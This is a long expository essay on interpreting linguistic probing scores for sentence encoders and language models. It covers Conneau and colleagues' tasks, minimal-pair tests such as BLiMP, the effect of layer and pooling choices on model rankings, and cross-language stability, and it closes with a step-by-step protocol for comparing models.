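Scores on a few simple tasks are weak evidence of overall linguistic ability. Conneau and colleagues tested eight versions of one LSTM encoder that differed only in their training. The version with the highest average probing score did worst on most of the downstream tasks. That average depends heavily on one task, in which the probe has to name a word that occurs in the sentence. Collections of about 200 datasets give a broader picture, but they can only include properties that someone has already labelled.

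### Two ways to read a score

The French translation encoder scores 90.3 per cent on SubjNum. On a narrow reading, this score measures only how well this probe can tell from the vector whether the subject is singular or plural. On a broad reading, it helps estimate the encoder's overall linguistic ability. SubjNum is then like a question in a school exam, which matters little in itself but helps the examiner estimate, along with other questions, how well the pupil knows the material.

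Treating a task score as a measure of one linguistic property only requires that the task isolate that property. Treating the total score as a measure of overall linguistic ability also requires that the tasks cover the language in sensible proportions, and that encoders that do well on some tasks tend to do well on the others. If they don't, there may be no single ability for the total to measure.

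Conneau and colleagues give some support to both answers to this question. They consider their ten tasks reasonably representative of different areas of language, but they do not claim the set is exhaustive and expect others to extend it. They also say the tasks are not meant to encourage special-purpose models built to get top scores. Yet they hope the set will become a standard benchmarking tool for new encoders. People use benchmarks to rank models, which usually requires a total score, but the paper does not calculate one.

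### Better at probing, worse at applications

One of these eight encoders was trained to translate into French, and another was trained on natural language inference. The translation encoder does better on nine of the ten probing tasks, for example by 90.3 to 80.7 per cent on SubjNum. But the inference encoder does better on eight of the eleven downstream tasks, for example by 84.5 to 79.3 per cent on the SICK inference task.

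Training on inference naturally gives an encoder an advantage on SICK. But the same encoder also leads by 83.5 to 77.7 per cent on SST-2, a sentiment task where that training doesn't obviously help.

Averaged word vectors, an even simpler comparison, score lower than the translation encoder on every probing task except word content (WC), but higher on six of the eleven downstream tasks. A system can evidently classify the sentiment of many sentences without information about word order.

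Seq2Tree, the encoder trained to write out parse trees, is the most extreme case. It has the highest scores of the eight LSTM encoders of this type on TopConst, TreeDepth, SubjNum and ObjNum, and the lowest on seven of the eleven downstream tasks. Its exposure to the parser's errors inflates its scores on those four tasks, but it also has the highest score on BShift, whose labels do not come from a parser.

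Conneau and colleagues suggest that an encoder may learn richer linguistic features from translation, but that shallower or more specialised features may be more useful for the downstream tasks. If so, the downstream tasks are a poor measure of linguistic ability too. Because probing and downstream scores disagree, we know that the two kinds of test measure different things, but not which is closer to measuring overall ability.

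### What correlates with what

Conneau and colleagues compared the two kinds of test more systematically by calculating Spearman correlations over more than 40 sets of sentence vectors. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings, and is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Scores on the word content task (WC) have a significant positive correlation with scores on every downstream task, while sentence length (SentLen) scores have a significant negative correlation with most of them. The researchers conclude that the downstream tasks do not require particularly abstract knowledge, because knowing which words occur already helps a lot. They also suggest that an encoder that discards sentence length has more capacity for interesting features.

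At least part of this pattern comes from six encoders, the autoencoders and parse-tree encoders in all three architectures. They have SentLen scores above 93 per cent and WC scores below 24 per cent, and they do badly on most sentiment and similarity tasks. They therefore push the SentLen correlation down and the WC correlation up, whether or not either property matters for the applications. The 40 or so sets of vectors also come from a small number of architectures and training tasks, so they are not 40 independent pieces of evidence.

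After WC, SOMO (detecting a replaced word) and CoordInv (detecting two swapped clauses) correlate positively with the most downstream tasks. They need the most sophisticated semantic knowledge of the ten probing tasks, so their correlations are the study's best evidence that a probing score can reflect something of wider use. The pattern is still uneven. SOMO, for example, correlates with SICK's inference task but not with its relatedness task, which involves estimating how closely two sentences are related in meaning.

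Some linguistic information may even hurt performance in an application. Scores on TopConst and the two number tasks correlate negatively with scores on several similarity and sentiment datasets. Conneau and colleagues point out that the SICK relatedness data deliberately include pairs in which one sentence is active and the other passive, so the two have the same meaning but different structures. An encoder that records structure in detail will give them less similar vectors, which makes the relatedness task harder.

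The study also tracked the translation encoders' probing scores during training. Scores on most tasks levelled off early, while translation quality, measured by overlap with reference translations (BLEU), kept improving. The WC score also kept rising, and the SentLen score fell. The systems were therefore still learning something useful that most of the ten tasks did not detect. Some of that learning may have been in the decoder, which the probes did not examine.

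### What an average hides

The averages in this table are calculated here from the published scores. All five encoders have the same LSTM architecture.

| Training | Average of all ten tasks | Without WC | Without WC and SentLen | SICK inference | SST-2 sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parse trees | 76.5 | 83.9 | 82.7 | 74.8 | 66.5 |
| French translation | 76.3 | 78.3 | 78.1 | 79.3 | 77.7 |
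| None (random weights) | 74.9 | 73.4 | 73.4 | 80.8 | 79.9 |
| Natural language inference | 71.3 | 69.5 | 69.2 | 84.5 | 83.5 |
| Autoencoder | 71.1 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 75.3 | 70.8 |

The untrained encoder averages 74.9 over all ten tasks, compared with 71.1 for the autoencoder. Without WC, the autoencoder is ahead, 77.0 to 73.4. Whether this training appears to improve the encoder's linguistic ability therefore depends on whether the average includes that one task.

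The untrained encoder is 71.3 points ahead on WC (88.8 against 17.5 per cent), which raises its average by 7.1 points relative to the autoencoder's. The autoencoder is ahead by a total of 33.0 points on the other nine tasks, which offsets 3.3 points of that difference, but 25.8 of the 33.0 points come from SentLen. On the remaining eight tasks, the two encoders are less than a point apart on average. The differences between their scores therefore come mostly from WC and SentLen, the two surface tasks, which, according to Conneau and colleagues, require no linguistic knowledge.

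An average gives every task the same weight, but the tasks with the widest range of scores have the most influence on the ranking. For the eight encoders with this architecture, WC scores range from 10.3 to 88.8 per cent and Tense scores only from 86.4 to 90.9. The difference between the highest and lowest Tense scores changes an encoder's average by less than half a point.

Other ways of averaging are just as defensible. If each task were rescaled so that always giving the most common answer scored 0 and getting everything right scored 100, the untrained encoder's lead over the autoencoder would shrink from 3.8 points to 2.7. Another option is to average within the surface, syntactic and semantic groups first, and then average the three results. The data can't show which method is right, because that depends on how much each property should count towards linguistic ability.

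In this small selection, encoders with a higher average probing score, excluding WC, mostly score lower on the two applications. The encoder trained on inference has the lowest average and scores highest on both applications.

### Would more datasets help?

A total score is much easier to justify with hundreds of datasets than with ten, because each dataset has its own flaws, such as parser errors or words that give away the answer, and across many datasets these should partly cancel out. In 2024, Waldis and colleagues introduced Holmes, a benchmark that probes the internal representations of English language models on many datasets, and used it to compare models of different architectures and sizes.

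*Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) uses FlashHolmes, a smaller version designed to be more efficient, and describes its contents. It has nearly 200 probing datasets for 66 linguistic tasks, in five categories:

| Category | Count | Share (per cent) | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morphology | 19 | 9 | Subject-verb agreement, irregular word forms |
| Syntax | 75 | 36 | Labelling phrases, linking a question word to its gap |
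| Semantics | 67 | 32 | Semantic roles, natural language inference |
| Discourse | 28 | 13 | Coreference, relations between parts of a text |
| Reasoning | 19 | 9 | Recognising paraphrases that use negation and antonyms |

The paper lists the number of "tasks" in each category, but these numbers add up to 208, so they presumably refer to datasets. The syntax category draws partly on the tasks of Conneau and colleagues, which are now only a small part of a larger set.

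How much the extra datasets help depends on whether their flaws are independent. Suppose the flaws of each dataset shift a model's score by a random amount with a standard deviation of σ, and that the shifts of any two datasets have a correlation of ρ. The average over k datasets then has a standard deviation of

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / k)

If σ is 5 points and the datasets' flaws are independent (ρ = 0), going from 10 datasets to 208 reduces the error from 1.6 points to 0.3. If the correlation is 0.2, the same increase reduces the error only from 2.6 points to 2.3, and adding more datasets of the same kind barely reduces it further.

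Simple tasks are likely to share flaws. For instance, if a model's vectors make it easy to identify words, the model will probably score higher on every dataset in which words reveal part of the answer. A larger vector may also give the probe an advantage on every task.

Even with a bigger set, the overall score depends on how the datasets are weighted. If every dataset counts equally, a gain of 10 points on every morphology dataset raises the overall score by 0.9 points, and the same gain in syntax raises it by 3.6. If the five categories count equally, either gain raises it by 2. Syntax has no linguistic reason to count four times as much as morphology. The proportions largely reflect which datasets were available.

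Broadening a benchmark also makes it less simple. FlashHolmes counts natural language inference as a semantic task, whereas Conneau and colleagues used it as an example of a task too complex to interpret. A model's total score on such a benchmark may therefore partly depend on the mixture of abilities that simple tasks were meant to separate. This is acceptable for estimating overall ability, but researchers then learn less from the score about what the vectors contain.

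Waldis and colleagues also compared Holmes results with downstream results and found that morphology scores correlate highly with reasoning, according to *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (2025). This is more encouraging than the mixed correlations of 2018. However, larger models tend to be better at most things, so size could produce a high correlation even if morphology had nothing to do with reasoning. A correlation among models of similar size would be more convincing.

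The same paper distinguishes formal linguistic competence, which Holmes measures, from functional competence, which is roughly the ability to use language to get things done. It focuses on functional competence and compares models using games, cognitive tests and question-answering benchmarks. Even a perfect measure of morphology, syntax and semantics would cover only part of what many people mean by linguistic ability.

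### Do probing scores predict performance after fine-tuning?

If probing scores measured general linguistic ability, they should help predict how well a model does after fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts its weights to a new task. The results of the two relevant studies that Belinkov reviews appear to conflict.

Lovering and colleagues (2021) used description length to measure how easily a probe could extract a property. They found that the easier a property was to extract, the more consistent the model's predictions were with it. Tamkin and colleagues (2020) randomised the weights of specific layers before fine-tuning a model, to see which layers mattered. The features that gave high probing scores were not always the ones that mattered in fine-tuning.

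The two results are compatible because the first relates how easily one property can be extracted to the use of that same property, while the second concerns where in the network the useful features are. Neither shows that a total score over many properties predicts performance on an unrelated task, which the broad reading would require.

Belinkov also knows of few cases in which probing has led to a better model. In one, probing and other methods had indicated that the lower layers of language models process local phenomena and the higher layers process global ones. Cao and colleagues used this finding to build a question-answering model whose lower layers process the question and the passage separately. They needed to know how the layers differed, which an overall score would not have shown.

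Belinkov concludes that absolute claims about the quality of a representation seem difficult to make. With good controls, probing can support relative claims, such as how easily a property can be extracted.

### Testing behaviour with minimal pairs

A researcher can also test a language model's grammar without a probe. Given a minimal pair such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump", the model assigns each sentence a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its words (or word pieces), given the words before them:

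log P(s) = log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The model passes a pair if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. The English set BLiMP has 67 datasets with 67,000 pairs in total, according to *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (Katz, 2026). Researchers have since built similar tests for more than a hundred languages.

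Minimal pairs avoid two problems with probing. They don't require training a classifier, which could learn the task on its own, and they measure the model's output, so a model can't pass because of information it encodes but doesn't use.

The pairing is essential because many things besides grammar affect a sentence's probability. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" is ungrammatical, but people are more likely to produce it than many long and unusual grammatical sentences. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) found a strong positive correlation between the log probabilities of the two sentences in a pair, though it was weaker for pairs that differed more in meaning. Most of a sentence's probability evidently depends on what the two sentences have in common, and comparing them cancels that part out.

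*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) points out that a model passes the test even if its preference for the grammatical sentence is extremely small. A model that passes may still give some ungrammatical sentences higher probabilities than unrelated grammatical ones.

The labels can be wrong too, since speakers do not always share the intended judgment. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) studies 348 BLiMP pairs, each rated by about 20 crowd workers, and 1,693 Quebec French pairs, each rated by 12 judges. It treats a label as unsupported if at most half of the judges choose the intended sentence. Language models are a cheap way to find pairs with unsupported labels, but using them makes the benchmark easier, probably because they reject some valid pairs that other language models would also get wrong.

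### Where probes and minimal pairs disagree

*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* compares the two methods on BLiMP for 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. Its very simple probe uses a single direction, the difference between the average vector of grammatical sentences and the average vector of ungrammatical ones. The researchers fitted this probe to sentences from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, then tested it on BLiMP.

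To compare the probe fairly with string probability, they also scored it on pairs, counting a success whenever it rated the grammatical sentence higher. Its accuracy ranged from 13.4 points below that of string probability to 6.9 points above, depending on the model. The probe did worse in small models, but in larger ones the gap narrowed and sometimes reversed. It did better on some BLiMP datasets in nearly all models, while probability did better on others.

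The choice of method matters most for a small model. All 25 models scored above chance on BLiMP when the researchers compared probabilities. But for the smallest, Pythia-14M, the probe met their criterion for success on only 13.4 per cent of the datasets, compared with 94.0 per cent for Qwen3-14B. Someone who saw only the probing results might conclude that the small model had learned hardly any grammar.

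*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* reports better results for probing. It trained a linear probe on 50,000 ordinary sentences and versions of them with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. The probe beat string probability on BLiMP and two other English benchmarks. The two studies' results may differ partly because this one chose the best layer for its probe, often a middle one, while the other always used the last layer.

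The probe in this study did worse than string probability at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones when both were grammatical. Its scores also correlated only weakly with string probabilities. So the probe seems to detect something closer to grammar than to likelihood in general.

The researchers then applied the English-trained probe to other languages. For Dutch, they scored the same benchmark both by comparing the two sentences within each pair and by comparing every acceptable sentence with every unacceptable one. Each score is the share of comparisons in which the acceptable sentence gets the higher value from the probe, so guessing gives 0.5.

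| Model | Within pairs: probability | Within pairs: probe | All sentences: probability | All sentences: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

For all four models, probability scores higher than the probe within pairs but lower across all sentences. This makes sense if probability reflects both grammar and content, since the effect of content cancels out only within a pair. The pattern doesn't hold for Chinese pairs, on which the probe scored higher than probability in all four models (0.75 versus 0.62 for Gemma-2-9B).

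*Linear representations* treats the two measures as complementary. If a probe succeeds where probability fails, the vectors may contain a distinction that does not reach the model's output. In the opposite case, the model is sensitive to a distinction that this simple probe can't read. A researcher making a claim about overall grammatical ability would need both measures, and would still have to decide how much each of the 67 BLiMP datasets should count.

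Asking the model directly whether a sentence is grammatical does not avoid this problem, because the model must also be able to answer questions about language. *Implicit Representations* cites a finding by Hu and Levy that such questions can underestimate what a model knows.

### Properties nobody has labelled

Any total also leaves out properties that nobody has tested. Belinkov notes that researchers must choose a property before probing for it and need data labeled for it. This limits probing to existing annotations, which are often in English and cover only certain properties. Researchers also tend to pick properties they already expect to matter for the model's task, which can bias their conclusions.

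Probing scores are especially hard to interpret as a measure of overall linguistic ability because there is no complete list of linguistic properties from which to draw tasks. The ten tasks of Conneau and colleagues each use a single sentence, so they can't test how a text holds together from one sentence to the next. FlashHolmes includes discourse, but only the parts for which datasets already existed. A model could also organise language into categories that linguists have never named, and no collection of predefined tasks would reveal them.

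Belinkov mentions one attempt to loosen this restriction. Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020) had a probe learn its own clusters of vectors while predicting a labelled property. Some matched known categories, such as expressions that refer to people, and others were categories that common datasets do not usually label. The method still needs one labelled property to start from, and someone has to work out what the members of each new cluster have in common.

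## Can probing scores be used to compare models?

Probing scores can show that a property is easier to read from one model's vectors than from another's, but they seldom show why. How models rank can also change with choices unrelated to the models, such as how many sentences the probe is trained on or which layer it reads.

Probing scores from different models may not be directly comparable, even when they come from the same toolkit. Krasnowska-Kieraś and Wróblewska ran their English and Polish experiments with SentEval, which includes the ten tasks of Conneau and colleagues. The user supplies a function that turns a list of sentences into a list of vectors, and SentEval then trains the same kind of probe on the same labelled sentences for every model. But the user decides how the function produces the vectors, so that step can differ between models.

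### What differs between two vectors

The most obvious difference between models is the length of their vectors. Eger and colleagues compared encoders whose vectors have between 300 and 4,096 entries. For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe has 301 weights on the shortest vectors and 4,097 on the longest. With 2,000 training sentences, the probe on the longest vectors has more weights than examples, so it can usually fit any labels, even random ones. Its accuracy on new sentences then depends heavily on how strongly training penalises large weights. With 100,000 sentences this problem mostly disappears, and longer vectors may even have an advantage because they give the probe more entries to use.

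Models that produce one vector per word also need a rule for combining, or pooling, them into a sentence vector, and this rule can change which model scores higher. Krasnowska-Kieraś and Wróblewska pooled vectors from BERT and fastText by averaging them and by keeping the largest value at each position. On the English word content task, fastText scores higher with averaging, by 46.7 to 45.5 per cent, but BERT scores higher with the largest values, by 35.2 to 24.4 per cent. The same reversal occurs in Polish. So we can't say which model better preserves the words of a sentence without specifying the pooling.

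Tokenisation affects the average too. If one model keeps "pineapples" whole and another splits it in two, the word counts once in the first model's sentence average and twice in the second's. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) tried four ways of getting a vector for a split word: averaging its pieces, taking the first piece, taking the last piece, and averaging the whole sentence. Averaging the word's pieces gave the most consistent results across models, so it is a sensible default, but consistency doesn't prove that the method is fair to every tokeniser.

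The models also differ in their training data and in what their architecture preserves before any training, as Conneau and colleagues showed with untrained encoders.

### Seven encoders in 24 settings

Eger and colleagues measured how much the order of encoders depends on the probe and its training data. They used seven frozen encoders, including simple baselines:

| Encoder | Source of the sentence vector | Entries |
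|---|---|---|
| Average | Average of the word vectors | 300 |
| pmeans | Average, largest and smallest values, joined together | 900 |
| Random LSTM | Word vectors passed through an untrained LSTM | 4,096 |
| InferSent | Training on natural language inference | 4,096 |
| QuickThought | A version of Skip-Thought recast as classification | 2,400 |
| LASER | Training on translation between many languages | 1,024 |
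| BERT | Average of the last layer's vectors | 768 |

They probed each encoder on nine English tasks. Six came from Conneau and colleagues, and the other three covered passive voice, subject-verb agreement and the distance between subject and verb. For each task they trained logistic regression, MLP, Naive Bayes and random forest classifiers (a random forest combines the votes of many decision trees) on 2,000, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 100,000 sentences. That makes 24 settings per task, each tested on 10,000 sentences.

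To compare two training sizes, they correlated the seven encoders' scores at one size with those at the other for each of the nine tasks, then averaged the correlations. A Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves, while a Spearman correlation uses only their order.

| Classifier | Lowest Spearman | Lowest Pearson | Average Spearman | Average Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
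| Logistic regression | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Random forest | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

The lowest correlations range from about 0.2 for Naive Bayes to 0.6 for random forests, and the averages range from about 0.6 to above 0.8. On average, the encoders rank in roughly the same order when the training size changes, but the order does change for some pairs of sizes.

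These figures are a little hard to interpret because Eger and colleagues counted every correlation with a p-value above 0.2 as zero. With only seven encoders, that rule sets any Pearson correlation between about −0.55 and 0.55 to zero, so the averages mix strong correlations with zeros.

They found the results for 10,000 and 20,000 sentences most stable, and those for 2,000 and 100,000 least stable. Stability here means agreement with the results at other sizes, and the two ends of a range will naturally agree least with the rest. The low score at 100,000, the size Conneau and colleagues chose, therefore does not necessarily count against the standard tasks. If the order of the models changes less as the probe gets more data, the order at 100,000 would be the most trustworthy and could still get a low stability score. Someone who has 100,000 labelled sentences has no good reason to discard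 most of them.

The type of classifier matters more. Results from logistic regression and the MLP correlate most strongly, at 0.79 on average. This is consistent with Belinkov's observation that a few earlier studies got higher scores from more complex probes but similar relative trends. Both logistic regression and the MLP have an average correlation of about 0.64 with random forests and only 0.20 to 0.24 with Naive Bayes. In the worst cases, the correlation with Naive Bayes is slightly negative.

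The Naive Bayes results are less worrying than they look, because Naive Bayes assumes that pieces of evidence are independent. That assumption suits word counts much better than vectors that spread information over many related entries, and few people would choose the method for probing. The disagreement with random forests is harder to dismiss.

### The region of stability

With 24 settings and no known correct order, Eger and colleagues looked for settings whose order many others share, which they call a region of stability. They illustrate the idea with three imaginary encoders, A, B and C. In the published version, four classifiers and three training sizes (high, middle and low) give twelve settings, which produce six different orders:

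| Order, best encoder first | Settings that produce it | Number of settings |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Logistic regression (high and low), MLP (high), Naive Bayes (middle), random forest (low) | 5 |
| C, B, A | MLP (middle), random forest (high and middle) | 3 |
| A, C, B | Logistic regression (middle) | 1 |
| B, A, C | MLP (low) | 1 |
| C, A, B | Naive Bayes (high) | 1 |
| B, C, A | Naive Bayes (low) | 1 |

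The region consists of the settings that produce the ranking A, B, C. Eger and colleagues call this the majority ranking, although only five of the twelve settings produce it.

The actual calculation considers all 5,040 possible orders of the seven encoders. For each task, they compared every order with the 24 observed ones and chose the order with the highest average Spearman correlation as the reference. On each task, a setting earned points equal to its own correlation with the reference, or zero if that correlation was below 0.75. The maximum total across the nine tasks is therefore 9.

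The toy table shows a weakness of this procedure. For three encoders, the Spearman correlation is 1 for identical orders, 0.5 if two neighbours swap, −0.5 if all three change places, and −1 for a complete reversal. The average for A, B, C is therefore

(5 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 1) / 12 ≈ 0.17

No other order does better, so A, B, C becomes the reference even though it hardly agrees with the table as a whole. The method always produces a reference order, even when the settings mostly contradict each other.

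Agreement was much better in the real data. Logistic regression with 10,000 sentences scored 7.6 out of 9, followed by logistic regression with 20,000 (7.3), random forests with 100,000 (7.2), and the MLP with 20,000 (7.0), 30,000 (7.0) and 10,000 (6.9). These settings therefore produced nearly the same order on most tasks.

Eger and colleagues warn against mistaking the region of stability for a "region of truth". Its location also depends on which classifiers the study includes. Logistic regression and the MLP tend to agree, account for half of the settings, and take five of the top six places. If the study had included two more tree-based classifiers, the region might well have been somewhere else.

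### Do rankings carry over to other languages?

Eger and colleagues then used logistic regression with roughly 10,000 sentences to probe encoders in Turkish, Russian and Georgian. For each task, they correlated the seven encoders' scores in one language with their scores in another. Many of the correlations with English were zero, and on subject-verb agreement, the Turkish and English scores correlated negatively. Only the task with swapped neighbouring words had positive correlations for every pair of languages. Scores in the three other languages correlated more strongly with each other than with the English scores, and the researchers concluded that English results don't transfer to other languages.

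An English ranking may be no better a guide to applications in other languages. Sentence length scores had only positive correlations with the three applications in English and only negative ones in Georgian. Subject-verb agreement, which is not one of the ten standard tasks, was the best predictor across the four languages, but it correlated positively in only 7 of 12 cases.

Krasnowska-Kieraś and Wróblewska found broad agreement between English and Polish. They tested eight encoders in both languages, two of which came from a parser very similar to the one that produced the labels. Without those two, the order on subject number is the same in both languages:

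| Accuracy in per cent | English | Polish |
|---|---|---|
| LASER | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| BERT, average | 90.8 | 91.5 |
| BERT, largest values | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| Sent2vec | 82.3 | 87.8 |
| fastText, average | 81.4 | 87.0 |
| fastText, largest values | 73.9 | 76.7 |

Correlations between the languages were visibly lower on two downstream tasks and on only one of the nine probing tasks, which is to classify a sentence as a question, a command or something else.

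Eger and colleagues consider their own result more plausible, because a good encoder should store the information that matters in a particular language. That is a reason to expect differences between languages, but it doesn't show that language caused the ones they found. Krasnowska-Kieraś and Wróblewska took their sentences for both languages from one parallel corpus and applied the same rules to both. Eger and colleagues changed much more than the language. Their word content task had 30 possible answers instead of 1,000, and their encoders also differed, because they switched to multilingual BERT and trained InferSent on machine-translated sentences.

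Class balance may matter as well. In an appendix, Eger and colleagues report tests with unequal English classes, at ratios of 1:5 and 1:10. On subject number and passive voice, the results typically did not correlate with those from balanced data. Their Turkish data for exactly these two tasks have ratios of 5:1 and 6:1, so the unequal classes alone could explain the mismatch between Turkish and English on them.

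If the researchers applied their earlier rule here, they reported a zero for any correlation too weak to distinguish from chance with seven encoders, including some that a larger set of encoders might have confirmed.

The Polish study shows that a ranking can carry over from one language to another when the datasets match. But it covers only one pair of European languages, and many of its encoders are two versions of the same model with different pooling. It is not enough evidence to assume that a ranking would also carry over to Turkish or Georgian.

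The right probe may also differ between languages. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) compared the selectivity of linear and MLP probes for a word's inflection and dictionary form, using modern language models and six languages. In English, the MLP probe was rarely more selective than the linear probe. In Turkish, it was more selective for several model families, especially for dictionary forms. A comparison that uses only linear probes could therefore underrate some models in Turkish but not others.

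### Trained models or architectures?

Leaving aside the two encoders from the parser, LASER did best in most of the Polish and English tests. It is a fairly simple LSTM network trained on 223 million pairs of translated sentences in 93 languages. The sent2vec model in the table above was trained on 3 million sentences in one language. Krasnowska-Kieraś and Wróblewska say they don't know whether LASER did well because of the size of its vectors, the amount of data or the number of languages.

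Belinkov points out that models tend to be trained on different data, so a difference between two models may come from their datasets. He cites earlier work that acknowledged that such results therefore support conclusions about existing trained models, not about architectures. A researcher would have to train several architectures on the same data to learn about architectures, or one architecture on several datasets to learn about data. Belinkov's example is a study by Zhang and colleagues, which found that models need less data to encode syntactic and semantic properties than to encode common-sense knowledge. He adds that there are too few experiments of this sort.

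Conneau and colleagues trained three encoder architectures on the same tasks, so their results support some conclusions about architecture, at least for models of that size and period. Outsiders can rarely make such a controlled comparison with current large language models, because training one is expensive and each company uses its own mixture of data. If Llama scores higher than Qwen on subject number, the reason could be the data, the tokeniser, the number of parameters or the training procedure.

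### Which layer?

A large language model has dozens of layers that can be probed. Feng and colleagues describe the last one as the most common choice for probing linguistic knowledge, and argue that in theory it contains the richest information about context. But the last layer also has to support next-token prediction, which may make other information harder to read.

Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, compared the last layer with the alternatives in nine models from the Qwen3, Llama3 and Gemma3 families. They trained logistic regression probes on averaged token vectors at eight points within every layer. Their 24 classification tasks, in 31 languages, are closer to applications than to simple linguistic properties, so the results are better evidence about the effect of the layer than about grammar.

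The three best models (Gemma3 12B, Gemma3 4B and Llama3 8B) kept their places wherever the probe read the vectors. The other six moved around:

| Average accuracy in per cent | Last layer | 60% depth | 60% depth, normalised | Best point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3 1B | 59.1 | 59.3 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
| Llama3 3B | 58.9 | 59.7 | 61.1 | 61.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6 | 58.3 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.6 | 56.7 | 59.4 | 60.1 |
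| Llama3 1B | 56.6 | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.5 | 56.1 | 57.6 | 58.1 |

Llama3 3B leads Qwen3 8B by 1.3 points at the last layer but trails by 0.3 when each model is scored at its best layer. This is the only reversal among the 36 pairs of models, although one pair becomes tied and another stops being tied. The choice of layer evidently matters mainly when comparing models with similar scores.

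Using the same relative depth for every model also favours some models over others. The best depth was around 70 per cent for the Qwen3 models and near 50 per cent for the other two families. When the probe reads the ordinary layer output at 60 per cent depth, Llama3 1B drops to last place.

The third column of scores comes from a normalisation step within the same layer, which rescales the vector before the layer's feedforward part. The vector has as many entries as the one in the second column, but the nine models score 1.0 to 3.1 points higher, a bigger difference than many of the gaps between them. One plausible reason is that tokens with very large vectors dominate an ordinary average, while normalisation gives each token a similar weight.

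The last column needs some caution. Odonnat and colleagues call it an "oracle" because it picks the best point by looking at the test scores. With over 54,000 evaluations for nine models and 24 tasks, it picks from about 250 points per model. Some of them will score well by luck, and a model with more layers has more points that could.

The choice of layer can also affect how a general model compares with a specialised one. Odonnat and colleagues found that Gemma3 4B could match GritLM-7B, a model built to produce text embeddings, without further training when they read Gemma's normalised vectors at 60 per cent depth.

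### Last token or average?

Models like Llama process text from left to right, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole sentence. In *PoolBench* (2026), a benchmark of pooling methods, Llama-3.1-8B's first-token vector scored 0.50 for sentiment in film reviews, while one method that combines all the tokens' vectors scored 0.88.

*Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* applies the tasks of Conneau and colleagues to large language models using the last token of each sentence, which is often a full stop. How a model learned to predict what comes next may affect whether it gathers information about the subject's number at the full stop, so a low score there doesn't mean the information is missing from the vectors of earlier words.

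The evidence on whether averaging does better is mixed. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) measured how well a single direction in the vectors separates two classes. For sentiment, averaging over tokens raised the score in all three models by 0.006 to 0.015, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but none of the gains was statistically significant. Taking the maximum over tokens always did worse. The paper notes that it fitted the direction to last tokens but applied it to all tokens, so this result doesn't show that the maximum is a bad choice in general.

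*Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) suggests that the choice of pooling rule can affect some models' scores more than others', which could change their ranking. It tried several rules on Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. On one dataset, averaging over the last five or ten tokens, or over the question alone, was often as good as using the last token. On the other, these alternatives often did worse, especially for Qwen. Comparing the two models under one rule would therefore put Qwen at a disadvantage that it doesn't have under another.

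### When every model scores well

Many simple questions may be too easy to be useful for comparing current models. For example, the tense probes of Klerings and colleagues are near-perfect, so their scores can't be used to rank Llama and Qwen.

When scores are just below the ceiling, models can still be ranked, but the ranking may mean nothing. On the Polish sentence-type task, six of the eight encoders scored between 98.09 and 98.57 per cent, a difference of only 36 sentences in a test set of 7,500. One of the parser's encoders came second in Polish, one sentence behind the leader, but last of the eight in English. Such small differences probably explain why the sentence-type task had a lower correlation between the two languages than the other probing tasks.

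Wrong labels can create a similar problem well below 100 per cent. Suppose a yes-or-no task has a share q of correct labels, and the probe gives the true answer in a share a of sentences. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the measured accuracy is

qa + (1 − q)(1 − a)

The measured difference between two models is then the real difference multiplied by 2q − 1. On the English Tense task, where the human check found 85 per cent of labels correct, this factor is 0.7, so a true lead of 10 points would appear as 7. Label errors that follow a pattern can distort the comparison more, as they probably did with Seq2Tree.

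### A protocol for comparing models

1. State the claim before running anything. A claim about an architecture requires training each architecture on the same data, while a claim about finished models doesn't.
2. Give every model the same sentences, preferably ones written after the models' training ended, so that none of the models can have memorised them.
3. Run both last-token and average pooling, and leave out special tokens. If the order depends on the pooling, report that as the result.
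4. Choose the layer for each model separately, using validation sentences, and publish the scores for all layers. A shared depth favours some families, and choosing on the test set favours deep models.
5. Repeat the comparison with vectors of equal length, for example by keeping only the directions along which the training vectors vary most. If a lead disappears, it may have come from the extra entries. The shorter vectors also lose information, so report both results.
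6. Put the entries of all vectors on a common scale and tune the penalty on large weights for each model. The same penalty restricts a probe more when the vector's entries are small. Don't compare individual entries between models, since Lee and Kondor show that even models with identical outputs can use different coordinates.
7. Train at least a linear probe and an MLP, each on several amounts of data, and show the order in every setting. Add a measure of selectivity or description length, because these can disagree with accuracy, as they did for ELMo's layers.
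8. Probe an untrained version of each model where possible, along with its averaged input vectors. The gain over these baselines is better evidence of what training contributed than the raw score.
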